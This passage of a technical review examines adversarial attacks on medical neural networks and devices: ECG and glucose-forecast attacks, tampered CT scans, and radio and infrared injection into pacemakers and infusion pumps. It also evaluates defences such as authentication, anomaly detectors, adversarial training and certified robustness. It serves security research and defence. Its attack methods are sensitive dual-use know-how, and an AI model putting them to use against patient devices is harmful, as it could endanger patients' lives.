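Here t is the correct answer and ℓ measures the error, as in training. The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives the rate at which the error changes with each number in the input, and the sign function reduces each rate to its direction, +1 or −1. Each number in the input therefore moves up or down by ε, whichever increases the error.

The effect is easiest to see if the network is only a weighted sum,

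s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and reports an abnormal rhythm when the score s is above zero. To raise the score, the attacker adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

change in s = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 in each input, the score moves by

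0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1

A score of −0.6 would rise to 0.4 and the label would switch, even though no input changed by more than 0.01. An attacker who could change only one input would have to change it by 10 to get the same result.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If each input moved by 0.01 in a random direction, the score would typically change by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03. A network can therefore work with noisy sensors for years and still fail against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on noisy inputs gives little protection. Networks trained on randomly disturbed pictures of handwritten digits still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial ones, about as many as a network without that training.

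The formula also suggests that devices with larger inputs are more exposed to tiny changes. A ten-second heart trace can contain 5,000 numbers, and a CT scan of the lungs more than 150 million. A glucose forecaster that uses two hours of readings, taken every five minutes, has only 24. With the same weights and the same ε, its score would move by 0.024. The weights in a real forecaster may well be larger, but an attacker on a glucose system will probably need changes large enough to see.

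It is less certain how far the linear case explains the failures of real networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that a network's response bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, which contradicts their assumption. The sum above still shows how small changes can accumulate, and the gradient-sign method still works on deep networks. A later version, projected gradient descent, accounts for this bending by taking many small steps, recalculating the gradient at each one and keeping the total change to each input within ε.

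### Heart traces

These methods come from research on photographs. On a heart trace, moving each sample up or down by a fixed amount leaves small square steps that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) avoided the steps in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* by allowing only smooth changes. They averaged each point of the added signal with its neighbours and looked for the signal that increased the network's error most after this averaging, a method they had described in an earlier version, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019).

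The attack targeted a 13-layer network that had won a public competition in 2017. The competition data contained 8,528 single-lead electrocardiograms, each 9 to 60 seconds long, and a tenth of them were kept for testing. The network sorted the recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise, with an accuracy of 88%. After the attack, it gave a different diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly. It labelled one recording normal with 99% confidence before the attack and atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence afterwards.

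Two medical specialists then compared 250 altered traces with the originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same class of rhythm. They correctly picked out the altered trace in a pair 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the cruder, square-stepped attack, they did so 95% of the time. In *ECGadv* (2019), a separate attack on heart traces, cardiologists also gave the altered traces the same labels as the originals. These are adversarial examples in the proper sense, since the traces still showed the original rhythm and only the network misclassified them.

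The attack also did not depend on one exact signal. When Han and colleagues added random noise to their altered traces and smoothed them again, they could still produce traces that the network misread from 87.6% of them. An attacker might therefore succeed even if the signal that reached the network differed slightly from the intended one.

The attacker in this experiment, however, knew all the network's weights, had the patient's complete recording and could replace it before inference. The experiment used a stored dataset, whereas an attacker on a live monitor would have to calculate the change before the heartbeats arrived. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the researchers thought a hacker would find it difficult to repeat the attack on a real device.

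An attacker might get around the timing problem with a universal perturbation, a single change prepared in advance and added to anyone's trace. Jia and Liao (2025) report in *SCAR* that this fails when the change is too small to notice, around 10 microvolts, because heartbeats vary too much from person to person. They instead used larger, visible changes that look like plausible heart activity and are meant to mislead the clinician as well. This makes the attack more practical but also more like an ordinary forgery.

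In a second paper, Jia and Liao (2025, *CPR*) report that networks for reading heart traces are accurate but still vulnerable to smooth changes of the kind Han's team devised. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect reader. Under attack, their new defence scored 0.632 and an older one that smooths the trace scored 0.541, so a monitor with either score would misread many patients.

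### The glucose experiment

In a 2024 laboratory study, Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a published model that predicted glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from recent sensor readings, insulin doses, meals and other records. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes measurements in sequence and carries information forward from earlier ones.

The data came from OhioT1DM, a public dataset, and covered six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. Each person contributed about 10,000 samples for training and 2,500 for testing. The team attacked seven models, one for each patient and one trained on everybody. They measured the error as

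RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (predicted − actual)² )

which is in mg/dL and gives extra weight to large mistakes. Before the attack, it averaged 18.3 mg/dL across the seven models.

The attacker wanted the model to predict high glucose for a patient whose glucose was normal or low, so that the system would recommend insulin the patient did not need. Software searched for false sensor readings that would produce this prediction. It could not change the meals, insulin doses or fingertip readings. The team also limited the false readings to values a patient might have: 125 to 499 mg/dL when fasting and 180 to 499 mg/dL after a meal. The results varied widely between patients.

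| True glucose and situation | Forecasts changed to "high", least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal, after a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low, fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low, after a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The team also used the lower limits of 125 and 180 mg/dL as its thresholds for high glucose, so every false reading was already in the high range when it entered the network. Given these readings, a forecaster that had no neural network and simply predicted no change in glucose would have predicted high glucose every time, for every patient. The LSTM often did better, presumably because it also took account of the genuine meals and insulin doses.

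Raising a reading from 80 to at least 180 mg/dL more than doubles it, although the paper describes this kind of attack as a slight perturbation. The experiment mainly measures the harm done by accepting unauthenticated data, and it provides little evidence on whether a neural network is more sensitive than other software. An experimenter could test that by keeping the false readings within a few mg/dL of the true ones, inside the sensor's ordinary error, and measuring how far the forecast moved.

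The experiment involved no sensor, phone or radio, although the paper's summary describes an attacker who compromises the Bluetooth connection between the glucose sensor and the phone app. The team changed the numbers in the dataset, assuming that an attacker could exploit Bluetooth weaknesses that other researchers had published. They also assumed that the attacker could read the patient's other data from a compromised phone.

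The attacker did not know the model's structure or weights, but the search ranked candidate readings by how much error they caused. A real attacker would therefore presumably need to run the model or a good substitute. The team stopped at the forecast and did not calculate insulin doses or simulate their effects on a patient, so the fatal overdose they warn of is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it.

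In a wider test by the same group, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 12 patients in OhioT1DM and adds two sets of hospital records, on which networks predict death and sepsis. It includes attackers who know the weights and attackers who don't. The paper is mainly about software that screens inputs for signs of an attack. It explicitly assumes that the attacker has write access to the path from the sensor to the app, and all its attacks are again simulations on stored data.

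### Tampered CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues added fake lung cancers to CT scans and removed real ones. A CT scan is a three-dimensional X-ray image made up of hundreds of slices. The team trained two neural networks to fill a gap in a scan with tissue that matched its surroundings. One network, trained on real tumours, filled the gap with a tumour, while the other, trained on tiny harmless nodules, filled it with tissue that looked healthy. All the training scans came from a free public dataset.

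Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then read 80 scans. They did not know that the team had added cancers to 30 of them and removed cancers from another 30. Counted by patient, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours. They found none in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed. On the 20 untouched scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings, so the tampering and not poor eyesight explains the errors. (For the removals, the paper quotes success rates of 94% and 95.8% in different places, both higher than the 90% that these counts give.)

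The researchers also tested a prize-winning lung cancer screening network on the altered scans. It reported cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours. They describe the network as completely fooled, but their detailed results show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed.

Warning the radiologists helped, but most attacks still succeeded. In a second trial, with 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the tampering and had to look for it. Added cancers still deceived them 60% or 70% of the time and removed cancers 87% or 90% (the paper's two summaries differ). They also mistook genuine findings for fakes. Crude forgeries were easier to detect. When the team merely pasted tumours into ten scans, one radiologist caught all ten but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

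The paper presents the result against the screening network as an adversarial attack on machine learning. But a tampered scan is a false measurement by the test above, because experienced people drew the same wrong conclusion from it. The screening network reported roughly what the image showed. The attacker did not need the network's weights, or even to know that the hospital used such a network, and a more robust network would have made the same diagnosis.

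The team tested whether an attacker could access scans on a working hospital's network, with the hospital's permission. They connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the network that carries its images, which took 30 seconds but required somebody to enter the scanner room. When they scanned a medical dummy, the computer captured the images in readable form because the hospital's system did not encrypt them. The supplier of the system's software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

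The team tested the two halves of the attack separately. The network test shows that someone with brief physical access could intercept scans in that hospital in about 2019. The trials with radiologists show that altered scans are convincing, but those scans came from the public dataset, and no radiologist diagnosed a patient from a scan that the team had altered in transit through the hospital.

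Making a convincing fake has since become much easier. Mirsky's team had to train its own networks, but the fakes in two more recent studies came from tools that anyone can use. In March 2026, the Radiological Society of North America announced a study of AI-generated X-rays, some of them made by ChatGPT, in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*. Even after a warning, 17 radiologists in six countries identified the fakes with an average accuracy of 75%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with two newer general-purpose image generators.

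An invented X-ray is still less useful to an attacker than an altered one, because it has to pass for an image of a particular patient, whose earlier images may be in the archive. RSNA reports that the study's lead author expects synthetic CT and MRI scans to come next. The use of synthetic content to tamper with part of a CT scan dates from 2019.

### Interference with the sensor itself

An attacker near the patient can sometimes act before there is any data to alter. A wire picks up radio waves as an antenna does, and the waves produce a small voltage in it. The heart's signal at the skin is only about a thousandth of a volt, so a weak transmission can compete with it. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, write the signal that the device receives as

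s′(t) = s(t) + m(t)

where s is the true signal at time t and m the attacker's. If m is much larger than s, the device in effect reads m.

Researchers connected an electrocardiogram machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. They then transmitted a signal shaped like a regular heartbeat. After a minute or two, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. A patient in ventricular fibrillation needs a defibrillator at once, so a false pulse reading could be fatal. But the researchers had made the attack easier by leaving two of the machine's leads unconnected within 5 cm of the antenna.

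The machine's filters blocked transmissions above 1 MHz, but they could not block a signal at the frequency of a heartbeat without also removing the heartbeat's own signal.

The team also tested implantable pacemakers and defibrillators outside the body. In open air, a transmitter of about 10 watts, one to two metres away, could stop a device from pacing or make it deliver shocks. When they put the devices and their leads in salt water, which imitates the body better, the distance fell below 5 cm. They assumed that the attacker knew the make and model and could perhaps buy the same device to practise on.

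Light can also cause false sensor readings. Some infusion pumps count drops of medicine as they fall through a beam of infrared light. In *This ain't your dose*, Park, Son and colleagues (2016) shone a second infrared source at the sensors of two pumps. Strong light prevented a sensor from detecting the real drops, so the pump sped up to compensate. Varying the light made the sensor register extra drops, so the pump slowed down. Over ten minutes, they could make a pump deliver either 3.33 or 0.65 times the intended amount of fluid. They did this in a laboratory with the light about 10 cm from the sensor, after extracting and studying part of one pump's software.

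The pumps had alarms, but the researchers found a pattern of light that did not set them off. They cite a published safety requirement that a pump with a flow sensor raise an alarm if the flow is more than 10% too high for over 15 minutes. This is a sensible precaution against a worn motor, but it fails here because the alarm depends on the sensor that the attacker controls.

More recent work has extended the range of attacks on sensors outside the body. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) reviews an attack on electroencephalogram (EEG) equipment, which reads brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers transmitted radio signals from about three metres away, through walls, and the electrode wires picked them up. A strong enough signal replaced the user's own brain activity in a spelling program, a drone controller and a meditation program. The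 wires hang in open air, so the longer range is consistent with Foo Kune and colleagues' finding that such attacks reach farther in air than in salt water.

*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) still lists implants among the devices at risk. It argues that attackers need only ordinary equipment and no specialised knowledge, since they mainly have to find the right frequency and power. That may be enough to disturb a sensor, but faking a convincing heartbeat signal takes more skill, and the infusion-pump attack required a detailed study of the product.

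The cardiac and infusion-pump experiments did not involve a neural network, though one that relied on the same sensors would receive the same false signals. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, 2021) combined the two lines of research. It calculated adversarial changes for a network that classifies individual heartbeats, then used a purpose-built signal generator to inject them into an electrocardiogram sensor's readings. This moves adversarial examples from a dataset to laboratory hardware, but the attacker needs both a suitable signal for the network and access to the sensor.

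### What the attacker has to know and control

The main experiments differ a good deal in what they gave the attacker.

| Experiment | What the attacker knew | What the attacker controlled | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces, Han and colleagues | All the weights and the patient's full recording | The digital trace before inference | Public dataset |
| Glucose forecasts, Elnawawy and colleagues | The patient's other data, but not the weights | The sensor readings | Public dataset, with the radio attack assumed |
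| Altered CT scans, Mirsky and colleagues | Nothing about the screening network | The scan before anyone read it | Public dataset, read by radiologists |
| Intercepted CT scans, Mirsky and colleagues | Where to find the scanner's network connection | The link from the scanner to the image network | Hospital network, with a dummy |
| Cardiac devices, Foo Kune and colleagues | The make and model | Radio signals near the leads | Laboratory devices |
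| Infusion pumps, Park and colleagues | How the pump detects drops | Infrared light near the sensor | Laboratory devices |

An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and black-box if not. The gradient formula needs the weights, but keeping them secret gives only limited protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues note that different networks often misread the same adversarial example, even if they have different structures or learned from different data. An attacker can therefore train a network for the same task, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real product.

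Neural networks in medical products may be easier to mislead with false inputs. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) reviews attacks on networks that read eye images, and reports that many medical networks share a few standard designs. It also cites a comparison in which medical images needed smaller changes than everyday photographs before a network misread them. One suggested reason is that medical images contain fine biological textures, to which a network can respond strongly. Another is that developers often use large networks that were designed for everyday photographs and are more complex than the medical task requires.

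Gaining access is usually the harder part of an attack. According to the review, projected gradient descent requires digital access to the particular image that the network will read, whereas an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern that works on almost any image, does not. In one hypothetical case, a dishonest eye doctor sticks such a pattern on the camera's lens so that another company's software reports disease in every patient and the insurer pays for treatment. The doctor needs no access to the hospital's network, but anyone who looks at the pictures might notice the pattern.

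An attacker who sends a plainly false measurement needs to know very little about the neural network. Anyone who can send a false glucose reading of 300 mg/dL can exploit the common knowledge that high glucose calls for insulin, even if the manufacturer has kept the network's weights secret.

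## Detecting and withstanding false inputs

A false glucose reading has to get through several parts of a system before it can change a dose. The app can check who sent the reading and whether the value is plausible, a trained detector can compare it with past data, and developers can make the neural network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Each defence stops only some false inputs.

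### Authentication of readings and images

To authenticate readings, the sensor and the app share a secret key. The sensor uses the key to calculate a short code, which it sends along with the reading:

code = MAC(key, reading, counter)

A glucose sensor can attach a message authentication code (MAC) to each reading, calculated from the reading, a counter and a secret key shared with the app. Nobody can predict the code without the key. The app repeats the calculation and accepts the reading only if the codes match and the counter has gone up since the last message. An attacker on the radio link who changes 80 mg/dL to 300 cannot produce the matching code, and resending an old, genuine reading of 300 fails because its counter is out of date. Encryption alone gives less protection, since some methods let an attacker alter an encrypted message without being able to read it.

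A scanner can protect its images with a digital signature, which it creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The DICOM image format supports such signatures, but the scanner itself has to add them. In the hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues, the intercepting computer sat between the scanner and the image network, so an archive that signed scans on arrival would have signed the altered ones too.

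Authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking readings, and it fails if the attacker obtains the key. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, call the second weakness the "verified attacker problem". A processor's timing and power use can reveal its secrets, and anyone who learns them can send messages that pass every check. The paper's example is a command for a pacemaker to pace at 300 beats per minute, but a stolen sensor key would let false readings through in the same way. Malware on a phone can also change a reading if the phone checks the authentication code and then sends the reading to the cloud without it.

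Authentication cannot help when an attacker makes the sensor itself produce a false reading, as in the experiments with radio waves and infrared light, because the sensor then calculates a valid authentication code for that reading.

### Plausibility checks

The next defence is to check the value itself, regardless of who sent it. The simplest method is a range check. For example, an app might reject any glucose reading below 40 or above 400 mg/dL, which would catch a crude forgery or a broken sensor but not a false reading of 300 mg/dL.

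A check on the rate of change is harder to pass. Suppose the app rejects any change of more than 20 mg/dL in five minutes. It would reject a jump from 80 to 300, but an attacker who adds 20 to each reading passes every check and reaches 300 after 11 readings, or 55 minutes. The check slows the attack and gives the wearer time to notice. A much tighter limit would reject some genuine rises after meals.

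Comparing related signals can catch false values that look reasonable alone. When Foo Kune and colleagues made a heart monitor report 66 beats per minute during simulated ventricular fibrillation, a sensor on a real patient's finger would have found no pulse, contradicting the monitor. A device can correct the error by itself only if the attacker controls fewer than half the relevant sensors. An attacker who can read the other signals may also choose a false value that agrees with them.

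*Sensor Supervision and Control Value Limitations in Networked Intensive Care* (Kühn, Stollenwerk et al., 2016) describes how to build such checks into a system that connects a ventilator, a blood pump and a gas blender to treat severe lung failure automatically. Each sensor's readings can carry one of three labels: safe, uncertain or fault. The system can also calculate some quantities from others, and staff or software can use these derived values to supervise the sensors. For example, it uses pressure and airflow to calculate a measure of how much the ventilator strains the lungs.

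When valid data is missing, the controller can freeze its settings or switch to a default that the designers chose for that fault. Kühn and colleagues designed the system for accidental faults and kept it off the hospital network for security reasons. An attacker might send an obviously false reading to freeze the treatment at a bad moment.

### Anomaly detectors and ROAST

A fixed limit usually applies to one signal at a time. An anomaly detector learns from past data which combinations and sequences are normal, then flags readings that differ too much from them. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues ask which patients' data such a detector should learn from.

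As in the group's earlier glucose experiment, the attacker can alter readings on their way to the app and see the patient's other data, but does not know about the detector. The experiments use three datasets, with one altered measurement in each:

- OhioT1DM again supplies the glucose data, this time from 12 people, and the attacker raises the readings.
- MIMIC contains records from intensive and emergency care. The network predicts death, and the attacker alters the pacemaker rate.
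- PhysioNet CinC covers more than 60,000 intensive-care patients. The network predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the attacker alters the heart rate.

Developers usually train a detector on normal data from all patients together. This works poorly when patients differ widely. One patient in the OhioT1DM dataset often has high glucose without any attack, and the detector missed many false high readings for that patient because they resembled the patient's usual readings.

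ROAST therefore selects patients before training. It simulates an attack on each patient and scores the impact at each moment t as

R(t) = S × (false value − true value)²

where S is the strength of the statistical link between the measurement and the outcome that the network predicts. The method then sorts patients into two groups by how their scores change over time, and keeps the group with the lower typical score. This left three of the 12 people in OhioT1DM, 889 of 13,000 in MIMIC and 11,299 of about 40,000 in PhysioNet. The detector learns from these patients' normal readings and an equal number of simulated attacks on them. Since S is the same for everyone in a dataset, the score really measures how far the attack moved the readings. It does not measure medical danger, as the team acknowledges.

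The main results cover three detectors on each dataset. ROAST raised recall (the share of attacks a detector catches) by an average of 16.2% against black-box attacks and 3.93% against white-box attacks, compared with training on everyone's normal data. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 would count as 16%.

The larger average depends heavily on one result, a gain of 89.8% for one detector on MIMIC. If all nine combinations count equally, the other eight average about 7%. The 89.8% gain is also weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the black-box attack on MIMIC used pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute, while the highest genuine rate in the dataset was 130. A rule rejecting anything above 130 would have caught every false value with no false alarms. The 27.8% gain for a detector on the glucose data is better evidence, because high glucose readings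 are often genuine.

In a wider test with five detectors and four kinds of attack, average recall was 0.72 for patients in the selected group. For the other patients it was 0.71, compared with 0.65 under ordinary training. Excluding patients from the training data therefore did not reduce their protection on average. But the detectors still missed almost three in ten attacks, and ROAST did slightly worse against projected gradient descent than training on all patients' data with simulated attacks added (0.62 versus 0.65).

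Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, mostly held steady. The exception was the nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each reading with the most similar readings it has stored. Its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39 in the white-box test.

ROAST also cut the detectors' training time by an average of 88.3%, but this figure excludes the time spent simulating the attacks used to select patients. On the glucose data, the simulation took about 25 minutes per person, or five hours for all 12. Training the slower of the two timed detectors then took 22 minutes less, so it would take about 14 rounds of training to save as much time as the simulation used.

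The recordings were too short to show what happens as patients recover or change treatment, and the glucose results rest on only 12 people.

### Attackers who know the detector

A better-informed attacker would look for a false input x′ that misleads the network without setting off the alarm. In the notation for adversarial examples, this means maximising

ℓ(f(x′; w), t) − λ · a(x′)

where a(x′) is the detector's anomaly score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Elnawawy and colleagues accept that such an attacker could reduce recall, particularly for detectors that are themselves neural networks, because gradients show how to lower their scores.

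Research on ordinary images suggests that attackers who take account of a detector can often get past one that had seemed reliable (*GraphRectify*, 2026). In *Learning to Verify* (2026), a detector set to reject 5% of clean images let through 99.8% of test attacks, or 53.8% when its training had included attacks on the detector itself. ROAST's recall figures are therefore best read as an upper range for recall against attackers who have studied its detectors.

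### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of readings that are attacks, r the recall and φ the share of genuine readings that the detector wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is a real attack is

P(attack | alarm) = rπ / (rπ + φ(1 − π))

Suppose a glucose detector catches 90% of false readings and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine ones, and that one reading in 100,000 is an attack. In a million readings, the detector would catch nine of the ten attacks but also flag about 10,000 genuine readings, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. A wearer whose sensor takes a reading every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day.

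In a laboratory test where half the readings are attacks, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. This is a reason for caution about ROAST's precision figures, because its main detectors are configured on the assumption that half the data are attacks, while nearly all data from real patients would be genuine.

For half of all alarms to be real in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only nine genuine readings in a million, or about one a year for each wearer. Waiting for three suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm would help. If errors were independent, the false-alarm rate for any three readings would fall from 1% to one in a million, while the detector would still catch 73% of attacks that lasted that long. But errors are rarely independent, since a loose sensor can give strange readings for an hour.

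A false alarm about an attack may be useful if it reveals a loose sensor, and a fingertip test is an easy way to check. Frequent false alarms are more dangerous in a hospital. Elnawawy and colleagues cite research linking them to slower responses to later real alarms.

### Repairing the signal

Software can also try to clean a suspicious signal instead of rejecting it. Ohemeng and Sheldon trained a network to restore heart traces disturbed by random noise, a gap of a third of a second, or electrical interference. They tested it on 100 short segments from four recordings. A second network classified the restored segments with more than 90% accuracy.

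These disturbances imitated the side effects of an attack on the processor and were not designed to mislead the classifier. Changes that are designed to mislead it are harder to remove. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao tested a different denoising method against smooth adversarial changes to heart traces, and it lowered the F1 score under attack from 0.532 with no defence to 0.384. They attribute this to the method keeping smooth changes because they resemble real heart activity.

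### Adversarial training

The remaining defences change the network itself. In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it is learning and teach it the right answer for the altered inputs. Instead of the average error on the examples themselves, it minimises the average of the worst error that an attacker could cause near each example:

minimise over w: (1/N) Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; w), tᵢ), with no change in δ larger than ε

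Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so developers approximate it by running an attack such as projected gradient descent on each training example. This makes training much slower but does not affect inference time.

In *CPR*, Jia and Liao compared several defences on PTB-XL, a public collection of heart traces:

| Defence | F1 without attack | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
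| Denoising | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training gave the best protection here and barely reduced performance on ordinary inputs. However, the network was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, and a manufacturer can't assume that real attacks will be the kind the network trained on.

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao trained one network on large, smooth forgeries of heart disease and another on small, noise-like changes. The network trained on small changes resisted 90.2% of the forgeries. The network trained on forgeries resisted only 2.98% of the small changes, slightly less than the 4.1% for a network with no defence. A network trained on both kinds still resisted 90.2% of the forgeries, but its accuracy on unaltered traces was only 71.2%. Jia and Liao consider this the best balance, though a network that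 misreads almost three in ten unaltered traces would be hard to justify in a clinic.

*FrameShield* (2025), which deals with unusual events in video, calls such a loss of ordinary accuracy an inherent part of adversarial training. One reason is that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine details that help with diagnosis but are easy for an attacker to change. The heart-trace results suggest that the loss varies a good deal with the attack, so a manufacturer has to measure it for each device.

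### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a new attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. In 2019, Han and colleagues suggested mathematical proofs of robustness for networks that read electrocardiograms. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) provides such a guarantee for almost any classifier.

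The method makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each and runs the network on all of them. The most common label becomes the output. Let σ be the size of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the output. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

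Suppose a network labels heart traces as normal or abnormal, the noise is 0.05 millivolts (mV) per sample, and 97.7% of the noisy copies come out as abnormal. Then

R = 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 mV

A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so most still get the same label. In the worst case, a change of 0.05 mV lowers the share labelled abnormal from 97.7% to 84%, and 0.10 mV lowers it to 50%, where the output could switch. The software estimates p_A from a limited number of copies and uses a cautious lower bound, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

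R measures the total size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples. In a trace with 5,000 samples, a total of 0.10 mV spread evenly allows a shift of only 0.0014 mV in each. A change of 0.01 mV in every sample, which is about the limit of what a clinician would overlook, has a total size of 0.71 mV, far outside the guarantee. Covering it at the same p_A would require noise of 0.35 mV, about a third of the height of the heart's signal. With that much noise, the network would probably no longer give the same answer for 97.7% of the copies.

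Stronger noise also reduces ordinary accuracy. With noise of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues obtained 67% accuracy on a large collection of everyday photographs, and could guarantee a correct label for 49% of them against changes of up to 0.5. With noise of 1.0, accuracy fell to 44%, and they could guarantee a correct label for 12% against changes of up to 3.

Jia and Liao consider the delay from so many runs too long for real-time heart monitoring. The delay matters less for a glucose forecaster, which has five minutes between readings, though the extra computation would still drain a small battery.

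The guarantee also applies only at the point where the software adds the noise, as *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains for sound recordings. Likewise, if preprocessing doubles the amplitude of a heart trace before the software adds the noise, a guarantee of 0.10 mV covers only 0.05 mV at the sensor.

### Certified and verified networks for medical signals

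Another approach limits how sharply a network can respond. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × |x′ − x|

A ventilator with three pressure sensors needs a limit on how far false readings can change its proposed setting. Taking the median reading and bounding the network's Lipschitz constant, L, provide that limit. If the median keeps an attacker from shifting the pressure reading by more than 1 cmH₂O, and L is 2, the proposed setting can change by at most 2 cmH₂O.

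According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a single run is enough to certify the output of a network whose Lipschitz constant, L, is known. A useful value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers is quick, but usually gives an L too large to guarantee much. Developers can also design the network to limit L. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that classifies heart rhythms.

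*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) shows that a network can pass this check and still be vulnerable if the value of L is loose. The networks tested read brain signals to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. For all nine people in the dataset, the outputs stayed within the calculated limit under attack, so the check passed. Yet a moderate attack lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to about 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

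The paper's title is a little unfair to certificates. The check that passed tested only whether the output had moved less than L allowed, which must be true if L is correct. Bindra also tested whether the winning label led by enough to survive the largest possible movement. This stricter test certified no outputs for any attack size above zero, which was the right warning. A manufacturer that reports a certificate should therefore state how many correct diagnoses it protects.

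Verification tools try to calculate every output a network could produce from a given set of inputs. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes one that now handles medical images and time series of varying length. For large networks, such as those that outline the lungs in X-rays, exact calculation is impractical, so the tool tests a sample of inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee is useful against random variation but weaker against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs that the sample missed.

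Small dosing networks are easier to verify. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network with two hidden layers to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. They proved that for every permitted concentration c,

c + largest rise caused by the dose ≤ safe limit

A second, computer-checked proof shows that if each dose meets this condition, the concentration never exceeds the limit, however long the treatment lasts. The proof applies to a simplified model of the body, and the network learned from 50 simulated patients. The team did not evaluate how well the network would treat an infection.

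### Why these guarantees do not cover a replaced reading

The vancomycin proof assumes that the reported concentration is correct. Suppose the safe limit is 40 units and the patient's real concentration is 35, but an attacker reports 10. The network may then output a dose that raises the concentration by as much as 30 units. That dose meets the proven condition for the reported value, but it can take the patient's real concentration to 65, which is an overdose.

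Certificates for small changes have the same gap. A glucose network might have a guarantee that no change of up to 5 mg/dL can alter its classification of a reading. If an attacker replaces a reading of 80 with 300, the change exceeds that limit and the guarantee for 80 no longer applies. The network may also have a valid certificate for its answer at 300. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a certificate gives the distance from the present input to the nearest one with a different label, but does not show whether someone has already tampered with the present input.

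They also argue that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. This is fair where a manufacturer uses a certificate instead of other protection. But they accept that the guarantee holds if something limits the size of the attacker's change, and earlier defences can sometimes provide that limit. For example, an app could reject any sensor reading that differs from a fresh fingertip test by more than 20 mg/dL. An attacker who controlled only the sensor could then shift that reading by about 40 mg/dL at most, from 20 below the fingertip value to 20 above it, and developers would know how large a change the network must withstand. Between fingertip tests, a system with one sensor has no such limit, so a false reading can still lead to a wrong dose unless something restricts the dose itself.

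## Attacks on the stored model and its computation, and the protections

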